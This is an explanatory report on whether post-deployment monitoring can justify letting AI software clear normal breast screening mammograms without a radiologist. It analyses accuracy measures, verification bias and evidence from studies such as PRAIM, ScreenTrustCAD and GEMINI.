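# Can monitoring of deployed AI justify letting it read medical screening examinations without a doctor?

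## How are screening examinations read now, and what would semi-autonomous AI take over?

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women without symptoms to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. The image is called a mammogram, and the doctor who reads it is a radiologist. Most European countries run public screening programmes that invite women in a set age band about every two years, and in most of these programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. Some programmes now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software trained on large collections of mammograms to estimate how likely an examination is to show cancer.

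Until recently, such software worked only alongside radiologists. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, announced European certification for a system that is allowed to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. This type of AI is semi-autonomous, meaning that it makes some final decisions alone, within set limits, and passes the others to humans. Much of the evidence for trusting it comes from years when radiologists still read every examination.

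### From the X-ray room to the next invitation

BreastScreen Norway invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years. A woman who attends has two X-ray views taken of each breast. In what is called double reading, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If both readers score both breasts 1, she gets a normal result and has no further tests until the next round. If either reader scores either breast 2 or higher, the examination goes to arbitration, which in Norway is a consensus meeting where two or sometimes three radiologists decide whether to recall her for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found that the median reading took 25 seconds and the median consensus discussion just under two minutes.

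Recall takes longer, about an hour of a radiologist's time, and involves more X-ray views, ultrasound and sometimes magnetic resonance imaging. If the images still look suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample (a biopsy) and a pathology laboratory tests whether it contains cancer. In Germany about a quarter of recalled women have a biopsy, according to the PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

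The screening pathway has more checks on false alarms than on missed cancers. Several more people review a false alarm before it can do serious harm. But once both readers have called an examination normal, nobody looks again until the woman notices a lump or is invited to her next screening.

In the Netherlands, when the two readers disagree, the case goes back to one of them, who can call in a third (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). Dutch readers recalled 2.3% of women in 2024, compared with 3.2% in Norway. The United States has no national programme, usually relies on a single radiologist, and recalls about 10%. Gommers attributes this partly to differences in screening practice and to worry about the legal consequences of missing a cancer. Replacing one reader with AI would still leave a human looking at every image in a European programme with two readers,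 but would leave no human reader in an American practice that uses only one.

### The measures, in 1,000 women

If 1,000 women attend screening at Norway's 2024 rates, the readers send 72 examinations to a consensus meeting, which recalls 32 women, and 6 of them turn out to have cancer. The other 968 get a normal result. This is the "around 97%" that Vara and others cite when they say radiologists spend their days on normal images.

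A few of those 968 women have cancer or soon will. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the group with ordinary double reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The Dutch figures give about 2.5. If we take the rate as 2, then 8 of the 1,000 women have cancer and 992 do not, and we can calculate the usual measures from these numbers.

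| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women whom the programme calls back | 32 / 1,000 = 3.2% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers that screening finds, per 1,000 women | 6 per 1,000 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed between screens, per 1,000 women | 2 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | Share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls | 6 / 8 = 75% |
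| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom it does not recall | 966 / 992 = 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 6 / 32 = 19% |

Specificity alone is nearly useless here, because a reader who called all 1,000 examinations normal would be right about 992 women and score 100%, but would miss every cancer. Sensitivity is the measure that matters for safety, but it can't be calculated until the two years are up and the 2 missed cancers can be counted. The recall rate and the cancer detection rate are available much sooner, which may be why programmes rely on them. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* compares eleven breast screening guidelines. All eleven use the recall rate and ten use the cancer detection rate, but only seven use the interval cancer rate.

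Both cancer counts measure reading accuracy only roughly. In the estimates Gommers collects, radiologists who recheck the earlier mammogram classify between 14% and 35% of interval cancers as missed. The rest grew fast, were hidden by other tissue, or left signs too faint to blame a reader for missing. So on average, fewer than one of the 2 interval cancers in the example is a clear reading error. Perhaps up to 10% of the cancers that screening finds would never have troubled the woman, which means a higher detection rate is not purely a benefit.

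### How a score becomes a decision

A radiologist reading a mammogram judges how likely cancer is and recalls the woman if it seems likely enough. Gommers describes this with two overlapping curves, one for women with cancer and one for women without. Mammograms of women with cancer tend to look more suspicious, but some look perfectly normal, and some mammograms of healthy women look alarming. Any threshold for recall therefore misclassifies some women. Lowering it catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women.

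AI makes the line between normal and suspicious examinations explicit. The software gives each examination a score, from 0 to 1 in some products and from 1 to 100 in others, and someone must set an operating point, the threshold at which an examination counts as suspicious. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported a comparison in which the same AI would have recalled 14% of women at one threshold and 41.8% at a lower one, while radiologists recalled 7.2%. Smaller changes in the threshold also affect results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), includes a Danish simulation with 257,671 examinations in which AI replaced one of the two readers. Raising the threshold from 9.57 to 9.71 reduced the cancers found by the AI and the remaining reader from 5.5 to 5.1 per 1,000, and the share of women recalled from 3.4% to 2.7%. A statement that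 an AI system "performs as well as a radiologist" therefore means little without the operating point.

A system can have two operating points. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective analysis, describes a scheme in which the software treats scores below a low threshold as normal and scores above a high one as suspicious, and refers the rest to the radiologist. The low threshold, which is the one that matters for autonomy, must be low enough that almost no cancers fall below it but high enough to spare radiologists a useful amount of reading. In the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 70% of examinations fell below it. One Swedish team chose its threshold in advance to remove about half the examinations, a workload target that does not limit the number of missed cancers.

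### Degrees of autonomy

The table lists the ways a programme can use AI, ordered from the least left to the AI to decide to the most. Its last column includes only errors that the usual readers would have had a chance to catch.

| Degree | Who reads | Error that no human reader can then catch |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to a reader | The usual radiologists, with AI marks on the screen | None |
| Check on missed findings | The usual radiologists, whom AI alerts after a "normal" verdict | None |
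| Independent second reader | One radiologist reads everything; another steps in if that reader and the AI disagree | A cancer that the AI and the one radiologist both pass as normal |
| Triage to one or two readers | One radiologist for low scores, two for high scores | A low-scoring cancer that the single radiologist misses |
| Autonomous triage | Nobody for the lowest scores, at least one radiologist for the rest | Any cancer that the AI scores as clearly normal |
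| Full autonomy | Nobody | Any cancer that the AI misses |

When AI only assists a radiologist, the radiologist can still catch every error but may be less inclined to. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the software "automation bias". In PRAIM, radiologists who used the AI viewer saw a "normal" tag on examinations that the software considered highly unsuspicious. They spent a median of 16 seconds on those, against 30 seconds on examinations with no tag. Reading times alone can't establish whether the tagged images were easier to read or the radiologists took less care with them.

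PRAIM also tested the check on missed findings, which it called the "safety net". This check works in the opposite order, with the radiologist reading first. If she calls an examination normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows her where to look and prompts her to reconsider. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times, accepted it 1,077 times, and found 204 cancers as a result. If the software fails, the woman is about as well off as she would have been without it, because the radiologist still reads every examination.

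When AI acts as an independent second reader, it replaces one of the two human readings. How the programme handles disagreements between the AI and the radiologist then becomes important. In the most common design in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, a second radiologist or a consensus meeting settles them. Another design skips this step and recalls any woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flags as suspicious, so the AI's false alarms lead directly to recalls. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluates a more cautious variant for British-style double reading, in which the AI counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. Otherwise, a human does the second reading as before.

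In triage to one or two readers, the AI score determines how many radiologists read an examination. In MASAI, the software scored examinations from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Autonomous triage sorts examinations the same way, but no radiologist reads those with the lowest scores, so a woman can receive a normal result that no human has checked.

PRAIM gives some idea of how many cancers could be missed if software read examinations alone. The software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, but radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers. That is about one for every 10,000 women screened, compared with roughly 20 interval cancers per 10,000 in the worked example. To find those 45, the programme recalled 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer, so having radiologists read "normal" images also meant recalling many women who didn't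 have cancer. The figure of 45 is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, and many of the radiologists could see the tag, which may have influenced their reading. Stefan Bunk, the second-named author, is a co-founder of Vara, whose product the study tested.

Some designs also let AI recall the women with the highest scores. This is safer than letting AI clear women on its own, because a doctor examines every woman who is recalled. Full autonomy, in which AI reads every examination alone, remains a research benchmark. Four of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed included it, but the reviewers left those results out of their pooled analysis because clinics don't use AI that way.

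### The case for change, and the evidence it needs

Europe is short of breast radiologists, screening is expanding to younger and older women, and reading millions of normal images twice is a poor use of radiologists' time. These are the usual arguments for using AI, but it would save less time than they suggest. Hovda and colleagues calculated that all screen-reading in Norway took 6.5 working years in 2024, about 9% of the work of the country's breast radiologists. Giving one of the two readings to AI would save 3.3 of those years. If recalls also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved.

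Autonomous triage could save more time. If AI cleared 57% of examinations, the share it tagged "normal" in PRAIM, and took one of the two readings on the others, the same arithmetic gives a saving of about 5 working years, or 7% of radiologists' time. This somewhat overstates the saving, because normal images are quicker to read. Reading only the remaining examinations might also make radiologists more accurate, though this is a hypothesis. Readers find rare things harder to spot, and in PRAIM the examinations without a "normal" tag contained about 14 detected cancers per 1,000, more than twice the overall rate.

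In the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, the expert panel suggests double reading with AI support and suggests against reading by a single radiologist with AI support, both on very low certainty evidence. Neither recommendation covers images that only AI reads.

The software has already scored hundreds of thousands of real examinations, with radiologists alongside to show where it went wrong. These data are an attractive basis for allowing more autonomy, but they describe the software and the radiologists working together, and the next step removes some of the radiologists. Removing them also makes the software's errors harder to detect. In PRAIM, the 45 cancers among examinations the software had marked normal could be counted only because someone was reading those examinations.

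The answer also depends on who collects the data and why. Real-world evidence, such as PRAIM, comes from data collected in routine care. Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's legal duty to collect and act on data about a device after selling it. In post-deployment monitoring, a hospital or programme does its own checks on the system it uses. These can overlap in practice. Vara's certified product comes with a monitoring system, ATMON, that tracks each site's operating point, equipment, recall rate and detection rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. A programme that relied on ATMON alone would be monitoring the product with the manufacturer's own tool.

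In *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) call rigorous post-market surveillance mandatory for any use of AI in screening, and name recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates as measures to monitor. All three count women whom the programme has recalled. If the AI clears a woman who has cancer, she is not counted, and the only effect is a lower detection rate than if her cancer had been found. Her diagnosis may come up to two years later, in a hospital that has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

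## How can AI be compared with radiologists during routine screening?

While radiologists still read every examination, a programme can compare the AI's decisions with theirs. Researchers have set up the comparison in four main ways, which differ in who sees whose opinion and in what happens to a woman when only the AI considers her examination suspicious. What happens to her can make the better reader appear worse.

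### Four ways to set up the comparison

In silent mode, the AI scores each examination as it comes in and stores the result where no radiologist can see it. The radiologists read as usual, and the programme recalls only the women they select. Google used silent mode in an NHS study. Silent mode carries almost no risk because care stays the same, and it shows whether images reach the software, how many examinations a given threshold would flag, and which cancers the radiologists found but the AI missed. But nobody calls back a woman whom only the AI flags, so the hospital learns whether she had cancer only if it is found later.

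In paired reading, the AI and the radiologists read the same examinations without seeing each other's opinions. If any of them flags an examination, it goes to arbitration, even if only the AI flagged it. Because every reader assesses every examination, researchers can later work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

AI can also act as an additional reader. The radiologists complete their usual double reading, including any arbitration, without seeing the AI's result. If they decide against recall but the AI flags the examination, a further panel of radiologists reviews it with the AI's marks on it. The programme still recalls everyone the usual readers select, so the AI can only add to the number of recalls and detected cancers.

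The fourth way is to compare separate groups of women. Radiologists read one group's examinations with AI, usually seeing its output, and the other group's without it. In both groups, women whose examinations are read as positive go on to further tests. A trial such as MASAI assigns women to the groups at random. Other studies compare clinics that use AI with clinics that don't, or the years before and after a programme adopted it.

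### What happens to the AI's positives

Suppose that an AI and a radiologist read the same 10,000 examinations. Between them they flag 60 women who have cancer.

| | Radiologist flags | Radiologist passes |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 45 cancers | 9 cancers |
| AI passes | 6 cancers | Unknown |

If the programme follows up every positive, the AI finds 54 cancers and the radiologist 51. The AI's sensitivity relative to the radiologist's is 54/51 = 1.06, so it finds 6% more. In silent mode, the 9 women with cancer whom only the AI flagged get a normal result, and their cancers stay undiagnosed. The AI's count falls to 45 and the ratio to 45/51 = 0.88, so the AI appears to find 12% fewer cancers than the radiologist, although the software and images are the same. No AI could score above 1 in this comparison, because the only confirmed cancers are those the radiologist found.

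This is verification bias, which arises when only some examinations are followed by the tests that reveal whether cancer is present. It is common in medicine. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the example of exercise tests for heart disease, after which some patients with a positive result have their arteries imaged but very few with a negative result do. In screening, the direction of the bias depends on whose positive results lead to further tests. If only the AI's did, the radiologist's 6 extra cancers would not be counted, and she would appear to find 83% as many cancers as the AI (45/54).

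The empty cell in the table holds the cancers that both readers missed, which affect each reader's sensitivity but not the ratio between them. If there are D cancers in total, the AI's sensitivity is 54/D and the radiologist's is 51/D, so the ratio is 54/51, or 1.06, whatever D is. With no cancers missed by both, D is 60 and the sensitivities are 90% for the AI and 85% for the radiologist. With 20 missed by both, they are 68% and 64%, and with 40 they are 54% and 51%. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, make the general point that a trial which investigates only positive results can estimate relative sensitivity but not absolute sensitivity. An AI can therefore match radiologists in a well-run paired study while both miss a third of the cancers.

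The cancellation holds only when each reader has one fixed threshold. Many papers compare the area under a curve (AUC), which combines sensitivity and specificity across all possible thresholds. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* warns that AUC can favour the wrong test when people with normal results on both tests get a weaker check for disease than everyone else.

### Waiting for the missing cancers

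Some of the cancers that only the AI flagged will surface later as interval cancers, so a silent study can correct part of the bias by waiting to count them. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* illustrates this with Norwegian data. With its threshold set to flag 10% of examinations, the AI flagged 5,546 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, or 0.93 times the radiologists' total. It also flagged 692 of 1,812 interval cancers, which brings its total to 6,238, or 1.04 times the radiologists'. The second ratio probably overstates the AI's performance, because a high score on an examination doesn't prove that the software marked the right spot or that radiologists who saw the mark would have recalled the woman.

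The length of follow-up also changes the result. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems with the original radiologists on Swedish mammograms, using four follow-up periods to decide who had cancer. The radiologists' measured sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. They outperformed the AI systems at 12 and 24 months, and the AI systems matched them at 36. Cancers diagnosed soon after a mammogram are mostly the ones the radiologists recalled, so a short follow-up favours the radiologists. Schurz and colleagues consider 36 months the shortest fair period and think short follow-up probably explains why an earlier review found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists.

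The argument about short follow-up is convincing, but a 36-month follow-up also has a problem. Where women attend every two years, it includes cancers found at the next screening round, some of which were not visible on the first mammogram. A high AI score on such a mammogram counts as a success whether the AI detected an early sign of cancer or was right by chance.

### Counting disagreements

In the worked example, the AI found three more cancers than the radiologist. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. It ignores the 45 cancers that both readers flagged, since these can't favour either one, and uses only the 15 on which they disagreed. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, giving (9 − 6)² / (9 + 6) = 0.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.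 With numbers this small, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. If the readers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur 61% of the time. The split would have to be at least 12 to 3 to be significant at the 5% level.

Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. If the 51 and 54 cancers came from two separate groups of 10,000 women, the difference between them would also depend on how many women in each group happened to have cancer. Its standard error would be about 10 cancers, compared with about 4 in the paired comparison.

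For autonomous triage, though, the difference between the two counts is the wrong measure. The ratio of 1.06 reflects 9 women who gain and 6 different women who lose. If a programme stops reading the examinations that the AI clears, those 6 go home with undetected cancer, however many others benefit.

### ScreenTrustCAD

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known paired study, ScreenTrustCAD, conducted at a Stockholm hospital. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and software from the South Korean company Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. At this stage they could see the AI's score and the area it had marked.

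The researchers then calculated what four combinations of first readers would have led to.

| First readers | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The main question was whether one radiologist with AI would find about as many cancers as two radiologists. The team had set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would tolerate, of a relative 15%, or 37 of the 250 cancers. It based this figure on an earlier finding that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. That margin is generous, since differences between individual radiologists are a poor basis for deciding how large a loss is acceptable in a programme with two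 readers. The study didn't need so wide a margin, because the ratio of cancers found by one radiologist with AI to those found by two radiologists was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the ratio for AI alone was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04).

The evidence that one radiologist with AI is better than two radiologists is weaker. The totals imply that the radiologist with AI found 19 cancers that the two radiologists would have missed, and missed 8 that the two would have found. The paper reports a p-value of 0.017 and describes the test as two-sided, but these counts give that value only in a one-sided test. A two-sided McNemar's test gives 0.034, and the exact version gives 0.052.

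The row for AI alone comes closest to autonomy. If the AI had been the only first reader, about 94% of the examinations would have had no human reader. By the same subtraction, the AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists passed and missed 23 that at least one of them flagged. Those 23 amount to about 4 per 10,000 women, compared with 1 per 10,000 in PRAIM, where the software passed a much smaller share of examinations. If ScreenTrustCAD had run in silent mode, the 19 cancers found only by the AI would have gone undetected, and the ratio for AI alone would have been 227/250, or 0.91. Dembrower and colleagues add that if AI reads alone, the decision must also take into account previous mammograms and clinical information such as current symptoms.

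Even this study did not follow up every positive. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later counted how many of the flagged women were recalled after the consensus discussion. It recalled 14.2% of women whom a single radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged (86 of 1,886). Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist. The radiologists may have distrusted the software. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers also say these mammograms may have contained signs less obvious to a human eye.

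In either case, 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged received no further tests. If 1 in 100 of them had cancer, that would add 18 cancers to the AI's 19. The true share is unknown, but the team plans to look for interval cancers among these women. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* gives some reason to expect a few, since it found that women whose examinations went to consensus and were dismissed had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had passed.

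### GEMINI

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as an additional reader at NHS Grampian in Scotland, in a study called GEMINI. It ran from February to October 2023 and evaluated 10,889 women. Two radiologists or other trained readers read each examination, and a third decided when they disagreed. None of them could see the opinion of the AI, a product called Mia. In 1,345 cases the AI suggested recall and the humans had decided against it. A panel of two or three senior readers then looked at the areas that the AI had marked.

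The panel recalled 55 of these women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the additional review raised detection by 10.4%, or 1 cancer per 1,000 women. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and four had not yet become invasive. The extra work was modest, and 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the software, because the senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, and no comparison group had the same lenient extra look without AI. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so at least one human reader had been suspicious before the AI's flag reopened the case. A further look at these 1,345 examinations was clearly worthwhile, but estimating how the AI would do alone would require different data.

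The AI also scored every other examination in the background, which let the researchers simulate 17 ways of using it. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that recall was unnecessary. At the chosen threshold, this approach still detected all 106 cancers found by routine reading and reduced reading work by 37%. Combining this approach with the additional review gave the study's primary result, which was 10.4% more cancers detected with almost no change in recalls and 19% to 31% less work, depending on the size of the panel. The margin for these comparisons was 10%, stricter than in Stockholm. But the simulation assumes that the first reader would be just as careful without a second human reader, and a human still reads every examination in all 17 versions.

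Of the 17,421 women who attended screening in GEMINI, 4,992 had examinations that never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Their recall and cancer detection rates were similar to everyone else's, so the loss probably did not distort the results. Another 1,260 examinations reached the AI but fell outside what it was designed to read. The study evaluated AI in 63% of the women who attended, and the 11 extra cancers come to 0.6 per 1,000 of all attenders. Two humans read every examination, so the examinations without an AI result were still read. A programme without those readers would have to notice the failure and find someone to read the backlog.

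Conditions were also more stable than in ordinary practice. The hospital postponed changes to its mammography machines during the study because earlier work suggested such changes could alter the AI's performance. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the software first, but time and governance rules didn't allow it. The AI then suggested recall for 14.6% of examinations, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same site.

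### Why separate groups are still useful

Neither study can show how a different way of reading would affect interval cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, a woman whose cancer only the AI flagged received treatment, so her cancer could not appear later as an interval cancer, as it could have if only two radiologists had read her images. Comparing interval cancer rates requires separate groups, one screened with AI and one without. Such groups also show how radiologists behave when they know that AI is involved, which researchers have to assume in a simulation.

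Comparing separate groups can mislead because the groups may differ in other ways. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the ratio of cancers found in two groups estimates relative sensitivity only if cancer is equally common in both. In a cervical screening trial they discuss, women were especially likely to withdraw if they were assigned to have a clinician take the sample rather than take it themselves. Women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease, so unequal withdrawal can bias the result even in a randomised trial. The same could happen in breast screening if many women refused AI, though only 0.5% opted out in GEMINI.

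Results from separate groups also depend on how the AI is used, not just on the software. Across the studies pooled in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI's effect on recall rates ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. The review attributes this variation to the choice of threshold and the handling of disagreements, not to the algorithm.

### Which radiologist should AI have to match?

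"As good as a radiologist" could mean as good as the first reader, the average reader, or the final decision after double reading and arbitration. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined a double-reading programme in which only one of the two readers had flagged 23% of the cancers that screening found. If both readers were equally likely to miss these cancers, each alone would catch about 88 of every 100 cancers that the pair finds. If an AI caught 92, its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it finds 4% more cancers than a typical single reader, even though it finds 8% fewer than the programme.

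The fairest comparison is with the readers AI would replace. If AI replaces one of two readers, the AI and the remaining radiologist together should match the existing pair. This was ScreenTrustCAD's main comparison. Autonomous triage in a European programme removes both readers, and any arbitration between them, from the examinations that the AI clears, so the AI should have to match double reading with arbitration. In an American practice with one radiologist, it should have to match that radiologist. A single first reader is a poor benchmark in any case, because individuals vary so much. For example, the Stockholm radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, while Grampian pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones.

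The easiest way to measure the average reader is with a test set. Everyone who reads mammograms for the NHS programme must take part in PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme. Each test has 60 difficult cases, with many more cancers than normal screening would contain. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* reports that, on two of these tests, Lunit's software had 91% sensitivity and 77% specificity, while 552 human readers averaged 90% and 76%.

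*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025), funded by Lunit, extended this to ten tests and 1,258 readers. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, sensitivity did not clearly differ between the AI (88.7%) and the average reader (87.5%), but the AI's specificity was clearly higher, at 87.4% against 79.2%. The researchers also checked whether the AI and the readers had marked the right spot, since an AI can flag a breast that has cancer because it marked something harmless elsewhere in it. On this stricter measure, sensitivity fell to 87.5% for the AI and 83.2% for the humans.

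A test set avoids most of the verification problem because the organisers already know from biopsies or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. They can therefore measure absolute sensitivity, at least for the cases in the test. Hundreds of people read the same images, so the organisers can also see where the AI falls within the range of human ability, and a hospital could repeat the test after each software update. But the result applies only to the threshold tested. Taib and colleagues counted a score of 10 or more out of 100 as a recall, while ScreenTrustCAD, with a slightly earlier version of the same product, used 53.4.

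People also read differently in a test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' original screening decisions on 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, with those of radiologists who read the same images knowing they were in a study. The original readers flagged 34% of the examinations and the study readers 59%. Sensitivity was 64% in screening and 84% in the study, while specificity fell from 96% to 67%. The AI had 69% sensitivity and 96% specificity, so it found more cancers than the original readers at the same specificity, but fewer than the study readers. However, Yan Chen's group at Nottingham, which worked on both PERFORMS comparisons, states in an abstract for *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* that PERFORMS accurately reflects real-life reading. That may be true of how it ranks readers against each other, even if they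 are all more suspicious during the test.

A more basic limitation of PERFORMS for assessing autonomous triage is that its organisers choose difficult cases, while triage removes the examinations that look easiest. The ten tests contained 318 breasts with cancer, enough to show whether an AI reads hard images about as well as people do. But they included very few of the plainly normal-looking examinations that the AI would clear in the hundreds of thousands, and the rare missed cancers would be among those.

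## What have programmes found when radiologists still read every examination?

Routine screening includes the plainly normal examinations that test sets lack, and two large studies have used it to compare radiologists working with and without AI. In PRAIM, which covered almost half a million women at 12 German sites, radiologists chose when to use the software. MASAI, a Swedish trial less than a quarter of that size, randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In both studies, radiologists using AI found at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. MASAI is the more convincing study, despite its smaller size, because it was randomised.

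### PRAIM and the choice of viewer

Eisemann and colleagues collected their data between July 2021 and February 2023, from 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. The sites screened 463,094 women, and the results describe 461,818 of them. Both figures are cited as the size of the study. Eisemann and colleagues excluded 1,276 women from the analysis: 610 who cancelled, 451 whose screening process was unfinished, 214 with technical problems, and one whose examination had switched groups midway.

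In PRAIM, the software scored every examination, but radiologists saw its output only if they used Vara's viewing program. Each of the two readers could choose that viewer or the site's usual one for each examination. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one reader submitted the report from Vara's viewer, which put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. In 59% of the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer.

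Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw counts are quite different.

| | AI group | Control group | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
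| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, raw | 14.5% | 15.6% | −7% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a marked rise in recalls into a slight fall. The reliability of PRAIM's results therefore depends on why the groups differed and how well the adjustment corrected for those differences.

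The two groups differed because the worklist showed the software's "normal" tag before the radiologist had picked a viewer. While the study was running, the team learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because marks drawn in one viewer did not display properly in another, which was a nuisance at consensus meetings, and because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious examinations, and of cancers, which made the AI look worse in the raw counts.

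Eisemann and colleagues had not planned for this and had to replace their original analysis. They simulated data with the same bias and looked for a method that recovered the true effect. The method they chose first calculates a propensity score, the probability that an examination ended up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. Overlap weighting then gives each examination a weight equal to its probability of being in the other group. Suppose a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 gets a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 90. Weighting the examinations this way for every pair of radiologists and both kinds of tag gives the two groups the same mix of readers and tags.

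This also explains the change in recalls. The AI group had more recalls even though it contained more examinations tagged normal, which suggests that the radiologists who used Vara's viewer most were those who recall many women anyway. Comparing each pair with itself removes that difference, but pairs who almost always or almost never used the AI then count for very little. The adjusted result therefore mainly describes radiologists who switched back and forth between viewers.

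### How much confounding is left?

Confounding is the distortion that arises when the groups differ in something besides the AI that also affects the result. Eisemann and colleagues checked for it in several ways. Adjusting also for the women's age, breast density, screening round and whether a third radiologist had supervised left the gain at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of pairs gave 19.0%. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which there was no real effect to find. It gave an average effect of 0.8%, and they conclude that no confounding remained. That conclusion is too strong, because the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6% and a test that keeps the model's assumptions can't reveal a source of bias that the model leaves out.

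One possible source is that the model includes only whether the software tagged an examination normal, not how suspicious the other examinations were. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough to trigger the "safety net" alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. These figures are unadjusted, and part of the gap may come from differences between readers, which the model does adjust for. Any gap left after that adjustment would favour the AI, because the AI group would have contained more visible cancers to begin with.

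The grades of the cancers are odd too. Pathologists grade invasive cancers from 1 to 3 by how abnormal the cells look, and grade 3 cancers tend to be the most aggressive. After adjustment, the AI group had 29% fewer grade 3 cancers per 1,000 women than the control group. The AI can't have changed which tumours were there, because the radiologists opened its output only after the X-ray. The AI group may have missed more grade 3 cancers, the groups may still have differed after adjustment, or the result may be due to chance. Chance is quite possible, since the paper compares many categories of cancer and the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. Incomplete records may also contribute, because grade was missing for 5.1% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 1.8% in the control group.

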